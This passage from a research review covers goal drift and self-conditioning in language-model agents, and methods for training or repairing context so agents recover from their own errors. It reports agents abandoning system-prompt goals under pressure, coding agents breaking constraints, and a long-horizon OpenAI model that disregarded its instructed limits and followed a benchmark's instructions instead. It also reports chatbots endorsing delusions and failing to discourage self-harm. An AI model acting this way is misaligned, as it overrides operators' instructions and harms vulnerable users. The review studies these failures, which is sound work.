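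In the reversal test, the original system prompt is gone, so the record makes 15 steps of faithful work look like disobedience. Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept buying profitable stocks. In one run with thinking, it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", and changed course.

Menon and colleagues suspected that models follow their own text more closely than another model's. But Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o mini's drift and not its own earlier strategy. The two tests differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A direct comparison would give a model the same bad decisions once as its own record and once as another agent's.

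### The emergency room and the coding agent

Menon and colleagues repeated the tests in a simulated emergency room with five seeds. The system prompt tells the agent to put insured patients first, but reports of deaths and bad publicity pressure it to treat the sickest first. The score is the fraction of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient is ahead of the insured one. Two insured and two uninsured patients form four such pairs. If the agent moves one uninsured patient to the front, that patient is ahead of both insured patients, so two of the four pairs are wrong and the score is 0.5.

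Models recovered much better here. After the takeover under pressure, only Qwen3 235B still drifted noticeably. After the goal-switching takeover, only Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Recovery may also be easier because up to four patients leave the queue at every step, so an old mistake can disappear without the agent correcting it.

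(A low drift score here only means that the agent obeyed. Many people would rather it treated the sickest patients first.)

Results from coding agents also suggest that robustness in one setting doesn't carry over to another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 with system prompts that put one value ahead of another, such as convenience ahead of security. The agents broke the system prompts' constraints more often over time when the pressure appealed to a safety-related value. GPT-5 mini, which had been almost immune to pressure in the hedge fund simulation, drifted most towards such values. Pressure increased drift in all three models, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

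### Errors stored in memory

Many assistants also have a memory outside the context, where software saves notes on past exchanges for the model to read later. A false answer can spread through these notes, or it can lead the user to base the next question on a false premise. *When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two routes.

Xiao and colleagues wrote a correct and a false version of the same answer and ran each conversation four times, giving the false version to the memory, to a simulated user, to both or to neither. Each of the 144 conversations had 15 turns, with the error at turn 3. The models tested were Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, and another model played the user. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the memory had stored the error (125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo), so the results don't show how often the memory stores an error.

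One turn after the error entered by both routes, it appeared in Qwen's ordinary answers 58 percentage points more often than in the clean run, and in OLMo's 64 points more often. After twelve turns, the differences fell to 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the stored notes and in answers to direct questions about the false fact. An operator who checks only the ordinary answers could therefore conclude too early that the error is gone.

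The memory route had the more lasting effect. The error gradually disappeared from a memory that the software rewrote after every turn, but remained in one that stored each exchange as a separate entry.

Xiao and colleagues then repaired the Qwen conversations before the third turn after the error. They measured how much more often the model gave the false answer to direct questions than in the clean run, averaged over the remaining turns.

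| Repair | Remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
| Dialogue restored, memory left alone | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory restored, dialogue left alone | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both restored | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The repairs used the true, error-free state, which an operator would rarely have. The causal model also includes no direct effect of one answer on the next, so the experiment provides little evidence about self-conditioning.

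### Real conversations with less history

In most real conversations, the history contains both useful material and mistakes, and nobody has planted the mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from two public collections. Qwen3 4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 gave new answers to the users' messages with different amounts of history.

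GPT-5 compared each answer with the one written with full history, judging quality and whether the answer stayed on topic. It saw the two answers in random order and could declare a tie. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 and on staying on topic in 75.

The table shows how many of the four models did about as well as they did with full history, or better. The criterion is generous because it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals of the two win rates.

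| History the model received | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of the answers | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing but the current message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries of earlier answers often worked better than the full answers. With the full history, models tended to go back over their earlier answers instead of addressing the new message. Summaries also reduced the median length of new answers by about 25%. This may explain part of the benefit for Qwen3 4B, which could write at most 1,024 tokens, including its reasoning. The judge flagged some of its answers as cut off, and shorter answers would reach the limit less often.

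Short histories can work because many messages hardly depend on what came before. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new requests that could stand alone. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier answer, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and the remaining 33.1% referred to earlier parts of the conversation without giving such feedback.

The answers in these histories came from the original conversations, not from the models under test, so Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model's own answers went back into the context. In that version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and GPT-OSS-20B did better with only the user's messages than with the full history. This could be because models rely too much on their own text. A simpler explanation is that the smaller models' answers may have been less useful than the recorded ones, which came from stronger systems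 such as GPT-4.

### Errors that carry over

Huang and colleagues also looked for cases in which an earlier answer had damaged a later one. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 answers by GPT-5.2 from 150 conversations. It flagged 104 answers (14.3%), spread over 59 conversations. The most common problem was that GPT-5.2 repeated the content or style of an earlier answer despite a new instruction.

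In one clear case, Qwen3 4B wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. The user then asked for an abstract and supplied a text that mentioned neither novel. The model listed both again, but not when its earlier answers were removed from the context.

Other examples are less certain. One user received code for UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, and then asked for t-SNE, another such method, instead. GPT-5.2 kept the Jaccard distance from the earlier code. Huang and colleagues count this as a bug, but scikit-learn's t-SNE function accepts Jaccard distance, which suits binary data like the user's. In another conversation, GPT-5.2 attributed an economics paper to the wrong authors. It had been unable to open the user's link when it wrote an earlier answer, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it drew on those authors'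 work for that answer, but this is hard to verify.

To rule out length as the cause, they took the three most common categories of error and replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. The annotator then flagged none of the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the annotator could flag an answer only if an earlier answer had caused the problem, and the unrelated text contained no such answers. Checking whether the new answers were correct would have been more informative. In one of them, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, so it treated the inserted text as its own.

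### Replaying conversations that went wrong

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed passages of up to 20 messages from real conversations to newer models. The conversations came from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. At each user message, the new model read the passage up to that point and wrote its own reply. Moore and colleagues scored this reply but never added it to the history. The design resembles the hedge-fund takeover, except that real people and a deployed chatbot produced the transcript.

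GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 86.2% for the original replies. But rerunning GPT-4o on the same histories also lowered the rate, to 50.3%. Moore and colleagues had chosen passages because the original replies were harmful, so a second attempt would probably look better even from an identical model. (The original products may also have used system prompts or memory that the replay lacked.)

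More history made some behaviour worse. In a separate test, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation before the passage. With 350 of these, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After they controlled for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour in the context, each additional 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4, so copying that behaviour can't explain the whole effect. The rest may not come from the chatbot's own text, because the extra messages also contain more of the user's beliefs and distress.

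Simulated conversations give mixed evidence of drift. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on simulated users in growing distress. The choice of model was the best predictor of safety failures, and the conversation's trajectory had a negligible effect. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated attacks to a depth of 101 messages and found that the share of safe replies kept falling, even as the simulated user's messages became safer. This suggests that the models were responding to more than the latest message, but it doesn't show that the accumulated context was the only cause.

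### Very long runs and a laboratory's own report

Agent runs can be longer than any of these conversations. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear relation to when the context window filled up. An average score would hide this pattern, because it can be the same whether every run declines a little or a few collapse completely.

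AI laboratories can observe long runs on real work, but they publish little about them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not predicted. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

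In these incidents, OpenAI's model kept pursuing its goal but disregarded the limits on how it could do so, unlike the hedge fund agents, which gave up their goal. In one case, it followed a public benchmark's instructions for submitting results, although its own instructions were more restrictive. A drift score that measures only progress towards the goal would show no drift in such a run.

The report doesn't give failure rates by run length or a comparison with runs with an edited history. It therefore doesn't show whether the model had forgotten the restriction, had inferred from its own earlier steps that the restriction didn't matter, or had more time to find a way around it.

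### What simulations and logs can establish

In the hedge fund simulation, researchers can show that the agent's past changes its behaviour by replacing that past and keeping the instructions fixed. But the agent always chooses between two goals, the pressure is constant, and the right answer is fairly obvious. Menon and colleagues also saw signs in some transcripts that the models knew they were in a test. Logs of real use don't have these problems, but their causes are harder to separate because long conversations differ from short ones in users and topics as well as length.

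Replaying a real log with part of its history removed combines some of the strengths of simulations and records of real use. It can show that the removed part affected the next reply, but not how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

In both kinds of study, the content of the history mattered, and models differed greatly in how they responded to it. The results on length were less consistent, since a long stretch of meaningless filler caused little drift in the hedge fund simulation, while real conversations had an effect that grew with the number of messages. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how much relevant material the context contains, which filler doesn't increase.

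### Where history helps

Nearly two thirds of the later messages in the conversations Huang and colleagues studied referred to something earlier, and every model did worse without any history. In one conversation, a user asked for references and then wrote that the second one wasn't working. To respond to that, a model needs the earlier answer that listed the references, but none of its other answers.

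A good record can also help an agent keep to its goal. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents under steady pressure keep to their goal partly by repeating what they did in their first steps, a habit that hurts them when the goal changes. GPT-4o mini's improvement after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase also suggests that a good record helps, even though Sonnet had been pursuing the temporary goal. This may be because Sonnet reminded itself of the final goal as it worked, but Arike and colleagues found only limited support for this explanation.

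The good results with summaries may not extend to agents. Huang and colleagues kept every user message in full, and their conversations had at most ten rounds. Agent software often compresses the whole context, including instructions and tool results, when it becomes too long. *The Horizon Gap* lists this compression as a separate cause of goal drift because it can silently erase part of the context.

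## Recovery experiments: training the model and repairing the context

A developer who expects mistakes in a model's context can train the model to perform well despite them, or repair the context so that the model never reads them. Training has produced full recovery only if three conditions hold. The errors must stay in the context while the model recovers, because a method that prevents or deletes errors doesn't show what happens when one remains. They must be the model's own, since a planted error may be easier to notice than one plausible enough for the model to make. The improvement must also carry over to new tasks and longer runs, or the model may have learned only a strategy that works in the training format.

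Training a model on its own output is an old remedy. In 2015, Ranzato and colleagues, who named exposure bias, trained recurrent networks first on correct text and then increasingly on sequences the networks had generated. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to revise its first answer. Simply asking a model to check its work had been disappointing, and *The Horizon Gap* notes that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside feedback.

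### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tests whether models handle an error differently when it appears in their own text. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and Tsui puts "The answer is 3" either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. The wording is the same in both places. Tsui measures the gap as

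blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

where accuracy is how often the model still reaches the right answer. A model that does so in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and in 20% when it is its own has a blind spot of 75%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and almost absent in reasoning models. The running-sum experiments didn't compare errors in the user's message with errors in the model's own answer. However, a model would normally reply to a user's message containing an error, but may treat an error at the end of its own answer as a good place to stop. In the 1 + 1 example, the model ended its turn. The design can't separate role from position, so Tsui attributes the gap to conversational role and makes no claim about authorship.

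Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models could therefore often find the error but did not check for it unprompted. Outside such a test, a developer would have to add the word without knowing which answers are wrong, and it might also lead the models to change correct ones.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common data sets for instruction tuning, the median example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that signal a correction. In two data sets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces from one of these two, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The tests were about mathematics, but fewer than 2% of the traces were, so the improvement carried over from other subjects.

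The fine-tuned model had a smaller blind spot, but it still failed to correct most mistakes on the hardest test set, which uses real mistakes from solutions by language models. Its blind spot there was only 0.21, but it reached the right answer in 23% of cases when the mistake was in its own turn and 30% when it was in the user's.

Tsui also found a direction in two small models' activations that separates the two roles. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more errors in their own text. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

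All these errors are planted. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Presenting mistakes as the user's therefore helps much less with natural mistakes than the 64.5% figure suggests, probably because models often lack the knowledge to recognize them.

### Slips planted in a chain of reasoning

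*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model then changed a detail, such as 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

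Every model sometimes recovered, including those without special training in reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and Mistral's Nemo 12B from 87.7% to 9.3%. The six models other than R1 fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points.

The two papers largely agree on the facts. A model that recovers in four cases out of ten has some ability to correct itself but doesn't use it reliably. Silver and colleagues also acknowledge that changed decimal points are easier to spot than a mistaken plan.

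They also found that the reasoning model QwQ 32B solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when the altered opening was its own, but only 24.0% when another model had written the opening. Its self-checking seems to depend on the text being in its own style. This is not true of all reasoning models, since R1 did about equally well in both cases, but it is a reason to train a model for recovery on its own transcripts rather than another model's.

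### A teacher that has read the whole task

In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on sharded conversations. One training problem begins with the question "How many laps has he finished?" The user then says that Ben planned to swim 30 laps a day for 10 days, and finally that he strained his leg after 3 days and had to stop. A model that answers after the second message will say 300, and this number is still in the context when the last message changes the right answer to 90.

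Their method, canonical-context distillation, uses two copies of the same model. A frozen copy reads the full task in a single prompt. The other copy reads the sharded conversation, including its own earlier replies, and writes a final answer y₁…y_T. Training then makes the second copy's predictions more like the first's at every token of that answer:

loss = (1/T) Σₜ KL( p(· | conversation, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p₀(· | full task, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

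Here p is the trained copy, p₀ the frozen one, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The frozen copy only scores text that the trained copy has written, so, as in DAgger, the feedback concerns situations that the learner has reached.

Lin and colleagues' teacher has the same facts as the trained copy and differs only in not seeing the earlier replies, whereas the expert in Ortega and colleagues' proposal had information that the learner lacked. By the end of the conversation, the user's messages fully specify the task, so the earlier replies give an ideal predictor no further information about it. Lin and colleagues leave the intermediate replies out of the loss because the teacher's context includes information that the user hasn't yet revealed at that point.

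The order of the two distributions in the loss matters. Suppose the trained copy assigns a probability of 60% to the answer 300 and 40% to 90, while the frozen copy assigns them 2% and 98%. Treating each number as one token, the divergence is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.02) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.98), or about 2.4 bits. With the distributions swapped, it is about 1.2 bits. The loss thus penalizes the trained copy for keeping a high probability on answers that the frozen copy rates very unlikely. Swapping the distributions gave somewhat worse results in practice.

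A low enough loss would guarantee similar behaviour. If the divergence between the two copies' distributions over complete answers is at most ε nats, the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, differs between them by at most √(ε/2). To guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points, ε can't exceed 0.02. But the loss is an average over tokens and ε is the total for the whole answer, so for an answer of 200 tokens the loss would have to fall to 0.0001.

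### What distillation achieved

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, with thinking switched off, on 6,000 mathematics conversations. The table shows its scores on six kinds of task, of which only the first resembles the training data.

| Task | Full prompt, before training | Sharded, before training | Sharded, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90.2 | 65.9 | 82.5 |
| Calls to software functions | 97.0 | 58.0 | 83.7 |
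| Database queries | 88.0 | 54.3 | 70.0 |
| Code | 70.4 | 33.2 | 49.4 |
| Descriptions of tables | 38.3 | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 13.6 | 14.4 |

The overall score rose from 41.7 to 55.1, a relative gain of 32%, while performance on full prompts hardly changed. Training closed 39% to 68% of the gap to the full prompt, except on the summaries, where the gain was not statistically significant. The transfer also works in the other direction. After training on 1,000 conversations with general-knowledge questions and no mathematics, the model scored 76.7 on mathematics.

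But much of the transfer doesn't depend on this method. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct final answers, using the same conversations, left the mathematics score at 65.9 but raised the average for the other five tasks from 36.9 to 46.1, compared with 49.8 for distillation. Perhaps any training on the last turn of a sharded conversation teaches a model to start afresh once it has all the pieces. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised the mathematics score to 74.8 but slightly lowered the rest.

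A stronger teacher did not help. When Qwen3 14B replaced the frozen copy of the 8B model as the teacher that reads the full task, the mathematics score reached only 69.9. This fits the idea that the student can already solve the problems and needs only to learn what it would have done with a clean prompt. The gain also varied between students. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 46.5 to 53.5 on mathematics, and Qwen3 4B only from 55.2 to 56.9, although both improved clearly overall.

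The model under test writes its own intermediate replies, so its errors stay in the context. But training may also have improved those replies, which would raise the final score without any recovery. Lin and colleagues checked for this by using fixed histories. They gave the model a complete mathematics problem, followed by an assistant turn that claimed to have solved it but gave a wrong answer. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%. When the user's message contained a wrong answer described as verified, the original model scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%.

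So the trained model resists bad history, much as adversarial training made small regression networks resist corrupted examples. It also resists the user's false hint, which suggests that it has learned to go back to the facts of the problem rather than to discount its own turns in particular. Consistent with this, training raised the model's per-token attention to the user's facts from about 4 times to about 12 times its attention to its own earlier commitments.

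This is the clearest case of trained recovery on new tasks, but it doesn't cover longer runs. Every test is a sharded conversation with one scored answer at the end, and no reply has consequences outside the conversation. The method also needs a clean version of the task containing all the relevant information, and it can't correct mistakes the model would still make when given that version. It may also help thinking models less, since they resisted self-conditioning in the running sum without this training.

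### Corrections from the user, and waiting for information

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use nearly the same idea as a reward. The model earns one reward if its final answer is correct, and another equal to the geometric mean of the per-token probabilities that the original model gives that answer after reading the full task. They train only on conversations in which the original model does better with the full task, since otherwise its probabilities would be a poor guide.

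Two results indicate how much of the damage comes from the model's earlier replies. GPT-4o read conversations that ended in a wrong answer and attributed the error to earlier replies in 70% to 90% of cases. That range depends on GPT-4o's judgment and covers only problems that the tested model usually solved when it received the full prompt at once. Lin and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with neutral text, which closed about 60% of the performance gap between the sharded conversation and the full prompt. This figure is firmer, but it comes from a single model.

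Chen and colleagues also study conversations in which the user first gives complete but partly wrong information and then corrects it. They report that their training beats ordinary fine-tuning in both settings and that gains in mathematics carry over to code.

Another approach teaches the model not to answer too early. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates whole conversations during training, including the model's own replies. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer if the user eventually reveals the whole task, or for writing "Abstain" if the user withholds part of it. The curriculum starts with full problems, then splits them into two pieces, adding a piece whenever the average reward reaches a set fraction of its initial level. Without these easier stages, the model would rarely reach a right answer and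 would have little to learn from.

On sharded tasks, performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and the rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. Much of this improvement probably comes from prevention, since a model that waits for more information leaves fewer wrong guesses in its context. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model copes with the wrong guesses that remain. Abstaining also can't help when a user gives a wrong budget and later corrects it, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the model had no reason to abstain the first time.

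### Agents that correct their own actions

In *ReflectPO* (2026), Li and Cai first measured how often an ordinary agent corrects its own mistakes. They ran Qwen3 8B on two multi-turn tool-use benchmarks and had GPT-5.6 Terra mark every clear error. At least one error appeared in 83.7% of runs, and 19.5% of all steps were wrong. The agent later corrected 18.7% of the wrong steps. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any. On the harder benchmark, which simulates customer service, that share was only 3.4%.

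Their training method creates examples of recovery. It looks for points where runs of the same task diverge and end in different results, and for loops in which an agent repeats itself. The software restores the environment to its state after the mistake, and a stronger model adds a hint about what to check. The agent then continues with the mistake still in its record. The training update removes the hint from the context, so the agent must learn to recover without it. The reward for a recovery is the difference between its final result and that of the original run.

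Ordinary reinforcement learning made errors rarer but hardly changed the recovery rates. ReflectPO reduced errors further and, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, raised the share of corrected steps by 2.49 percentage points and the share of fully recovered runs by 2.70 points. If the starting rates are still about 19% and 14%, the trained agent leaves nearly four in five of its errors uncorrected.

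The overall benchmark score rose from 39.6 to 45.4, but at most 2.1 points of this gain can be due to better recovery. Those points came from adding the recovery examples, which may also have taught the agent to avoid mistakes in the first place. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 1.7 points, and crediting individual actions more precisely added another 1.9.

ReflectPO nevertheless meets more of the conditions than the other methods. The errors are the agent's own, they stay in the record, and the test benchmarks differ from the training environments. The success rate on one benchmark's long-context tasks rose from 36.5% to 45.5%, though this is not a recovery rate. In one successful example of what the training aims for, an agent set a spending limit of 20,000 in the wrong currency, noticed in its next reasoning step that it should have used the converted amount, and changed the limit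 to 2,857.14 dollars.

### Resetting the conversation

Repairing the context is often cheaper than training. Lin and colleagues compared several repairs on the same sharded mathematics problems.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9% |
| Model checks before each reply whether it has all the information | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 4B rewrites the conversation as one request | 68.0% |
| Model restates the current goal before each reply | 72.8% |
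| Qwen3 8B rewrites the conversation as one request | 79.6% |
| Neutral text replaces the model's earlier replies | 80.6% |
| Distillation, conversation left as it is | 82.5% |

The quality of a rewrite depends on the model that writes it, because that model also has to read the misleading replies. The two prompts that ask the model to review the conversation so far have a similar weakness. They helped the original model but lowered the trained model's accuracy from 82.5% to 79.6% and 77.7%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a wrong summary of the goal adds another misleading statement to the context.

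The large effect of neutral text is surprising because the earlier experiment, which replaced replies with "Acknowledged", recovered only about a seventh of the gap to the full instruction. The tasks may explain the difference. In school mathematics, a premature answer is almost never worth keeping, but the earlier experiment included coding tasks, where removing drafts did harm. The earlier experiment also tested five other models, some much stronger.

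### Rewinding the agent and its files

Resetting the context doesn't undo changes the agent has already made to its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the context and files to that point and adds the note.

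The rewinding experiment used 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden, ordered list of requirements. After every submission, the agent learns which requirement it fails first, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks without rewinding and 87.8% with it. Rewinding helped more on tasks that took more steps.

To test recovery directly, Zhuang and colleagues continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways from the same point. GPT-5.4 completed 8% of the tasks when the failed history and files were left in place and it was prompted to try a different approach, compared with 30% with rewinding.

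The ablation shows what happens when the software restores only part of the earlier state.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full rewinding | 87.8% |
| Files restored, context not rewound | 65.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |
| Both restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Context rewound, files not restored | 43.9% |

Rewinding the context alone is worse than not rewinding. The context then describes an earlier state than the one the files are in, a mismatch that Pakhomov and colleagues found harmful when they edited agents' histories. Rewinding without a note is also worse than carrying on, presumably because the agent repeats the mistake. Restoring the files but keeping the failed attempts in the context lowers performance by 22 points. The failed attempts may be influencing the agent's later behavior, but the context also describes changes that no longer exist, so the drop isn't clean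 evidence of self-conditioning.

In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged. GPT-5.4 mini used a wrong setting that overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. Without rewinding, it noticed the mistake and made new damaged files, but these didn't match the originals, which better reasoning could not have restored. With rewinding, it returned to the moment before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

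The method restores only the working directory, so in many environments it can't undo everything an agent does, such as sending an email or calling an outside service. It also depends on the agent learning that it has failed. A checking program reported failures in these tests, but in ordinary work an agent may not find out. The benchmark also suits the method, because Zhuang and colleagues built it around operations that the usual tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

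### Learning when to rewind

An agent also has to know when to use a rewind function. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave one to models in four text-based environments, including the puzzle games Minesweeper and Sokoban. Most models did no better with it, and several did worse. A version of Qwen3 4B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved 54.6% of the Minesweeper boards without rewinding and 51.6% with it.

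Their method, ReTRAIL, trains the model both to act and to write a short reflection before it rewinds. For actions, it compares different continuations from the same restored state. For the reflection, the reward is

reward = progress after rewinding − progress on the abandoned path

with both measured from the state to which the agent returned. Only the text of the reflection earns this reward, so the agent doesn't directly profit from first doing badly.

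| Environment | No rewinding | Rewinding within one attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| Sokoban | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

In the last column, the agent can go back even after a fatal move. This helps a great deal in Minesweeper, because the agent has then learned where a mine is. The best rival method reached 70.8% under the same rules, so the training matters, but the 95.3% score comes from a game in which the agent can undo fatal moves. Rewinding within a single attempt helps less but is more relevant to ordinary work. Its benefit grew from 1.3 percentage points on short tasks to 7.8 on long ones.

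The most telling result for self-conditioning comes from an ablation in which Ye and colleagues replaced the reflection with the full record of the abandoned attempt, which contains at least as much information. Success over three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7% in Minesweeper and from 93.7% to 87.2% in Sokoban. Part of the drop may have other causes, since the raw record is longer and the training had optimised the reflections. But the result is consistent with the idea that a detailed record of failure harms later attempts despite the useful information it contains.

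### Removing errors and recovering from them

Accuracy on sharded mathematics is similar whether the model's replies are replaced with neutral text (80.6%) or the model is trained to cope with them (82.5%). But repairing the context does not change the model. After someone rewinds a bad transcript, GPT-5.4 is no better at continuing one and will need the same help next time. A sliding window, which helped in the running sum by dropping old turns, has the same limitation.

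Removal also requires deciding what to remove. This is easy in the sharded conversations, because the user's messages contain the whole task and every earlier reply can be dropped. It is harder for an agent, whose history mixes errors with results it needs, because reliably identifying the errors is the hardest part of recovering from them.

Rewinding with a note is close to the remedy in the theory of self-delusion, which is to learn from the results of one's actions but not from the actions themselves. A note such as "this setting overwrites the source files" keeps the result and leaves out the long series of actions that led to it. But the note, like the actions, is the model's own output. If the model draws the wrong lesson, the agent restarts with a false belief that nothing in the restored context contradicts.

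### What distrust might cost

A model that has learned to ignore its own replies might also ignore useful information in them. Lin and colleagues tested this by having the trained model invent a random number during a sharded conversation. At the end, the user asked for the sum of that number and the answer to the problem. The number appeared only in the model's earlier reply, so the model needed that reply to answer correctly. Accuracy was 82.5%, the same as without the extra step.

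The model can therefore still look up something in its own text when asked. This is an easy case, since the request identifies the number and a random number can't be wrong. It is harder to decide, without being told, whether an earlier conclusion is sound enough to build on. Similarly, the fine-tuning that protected Llama against chosen demonstrations didn't harm its ability to learn an unrelated task, but that task contained nothing deliberately misleading.

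Coding results provide some indirect evidence that training can be more selective than deletion. Deleting earlier replies lowered scores on sharded coding tasks, while distillation raised Qwen3 8B's score, though the comparison is loose because the models differ. This may be because a trained model can still use a good draft, whereas deletion removes both good and bad drafts.

In ordinary conversation, ignoring most of the history seems to do little harm. Huang and colleagues found that short histories often worked as well as full ones and used about an eighth of the context. They also designed a filter that leaves out earlier answers only in some cases. Ignoring the history is riskier for agents, because their earlier replies may be the only record of what they have already tried. Canonical-context distillation trains a model to match a teacher that has never seen the model's earlier replies,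 so it never rewards the model for making good use of them.
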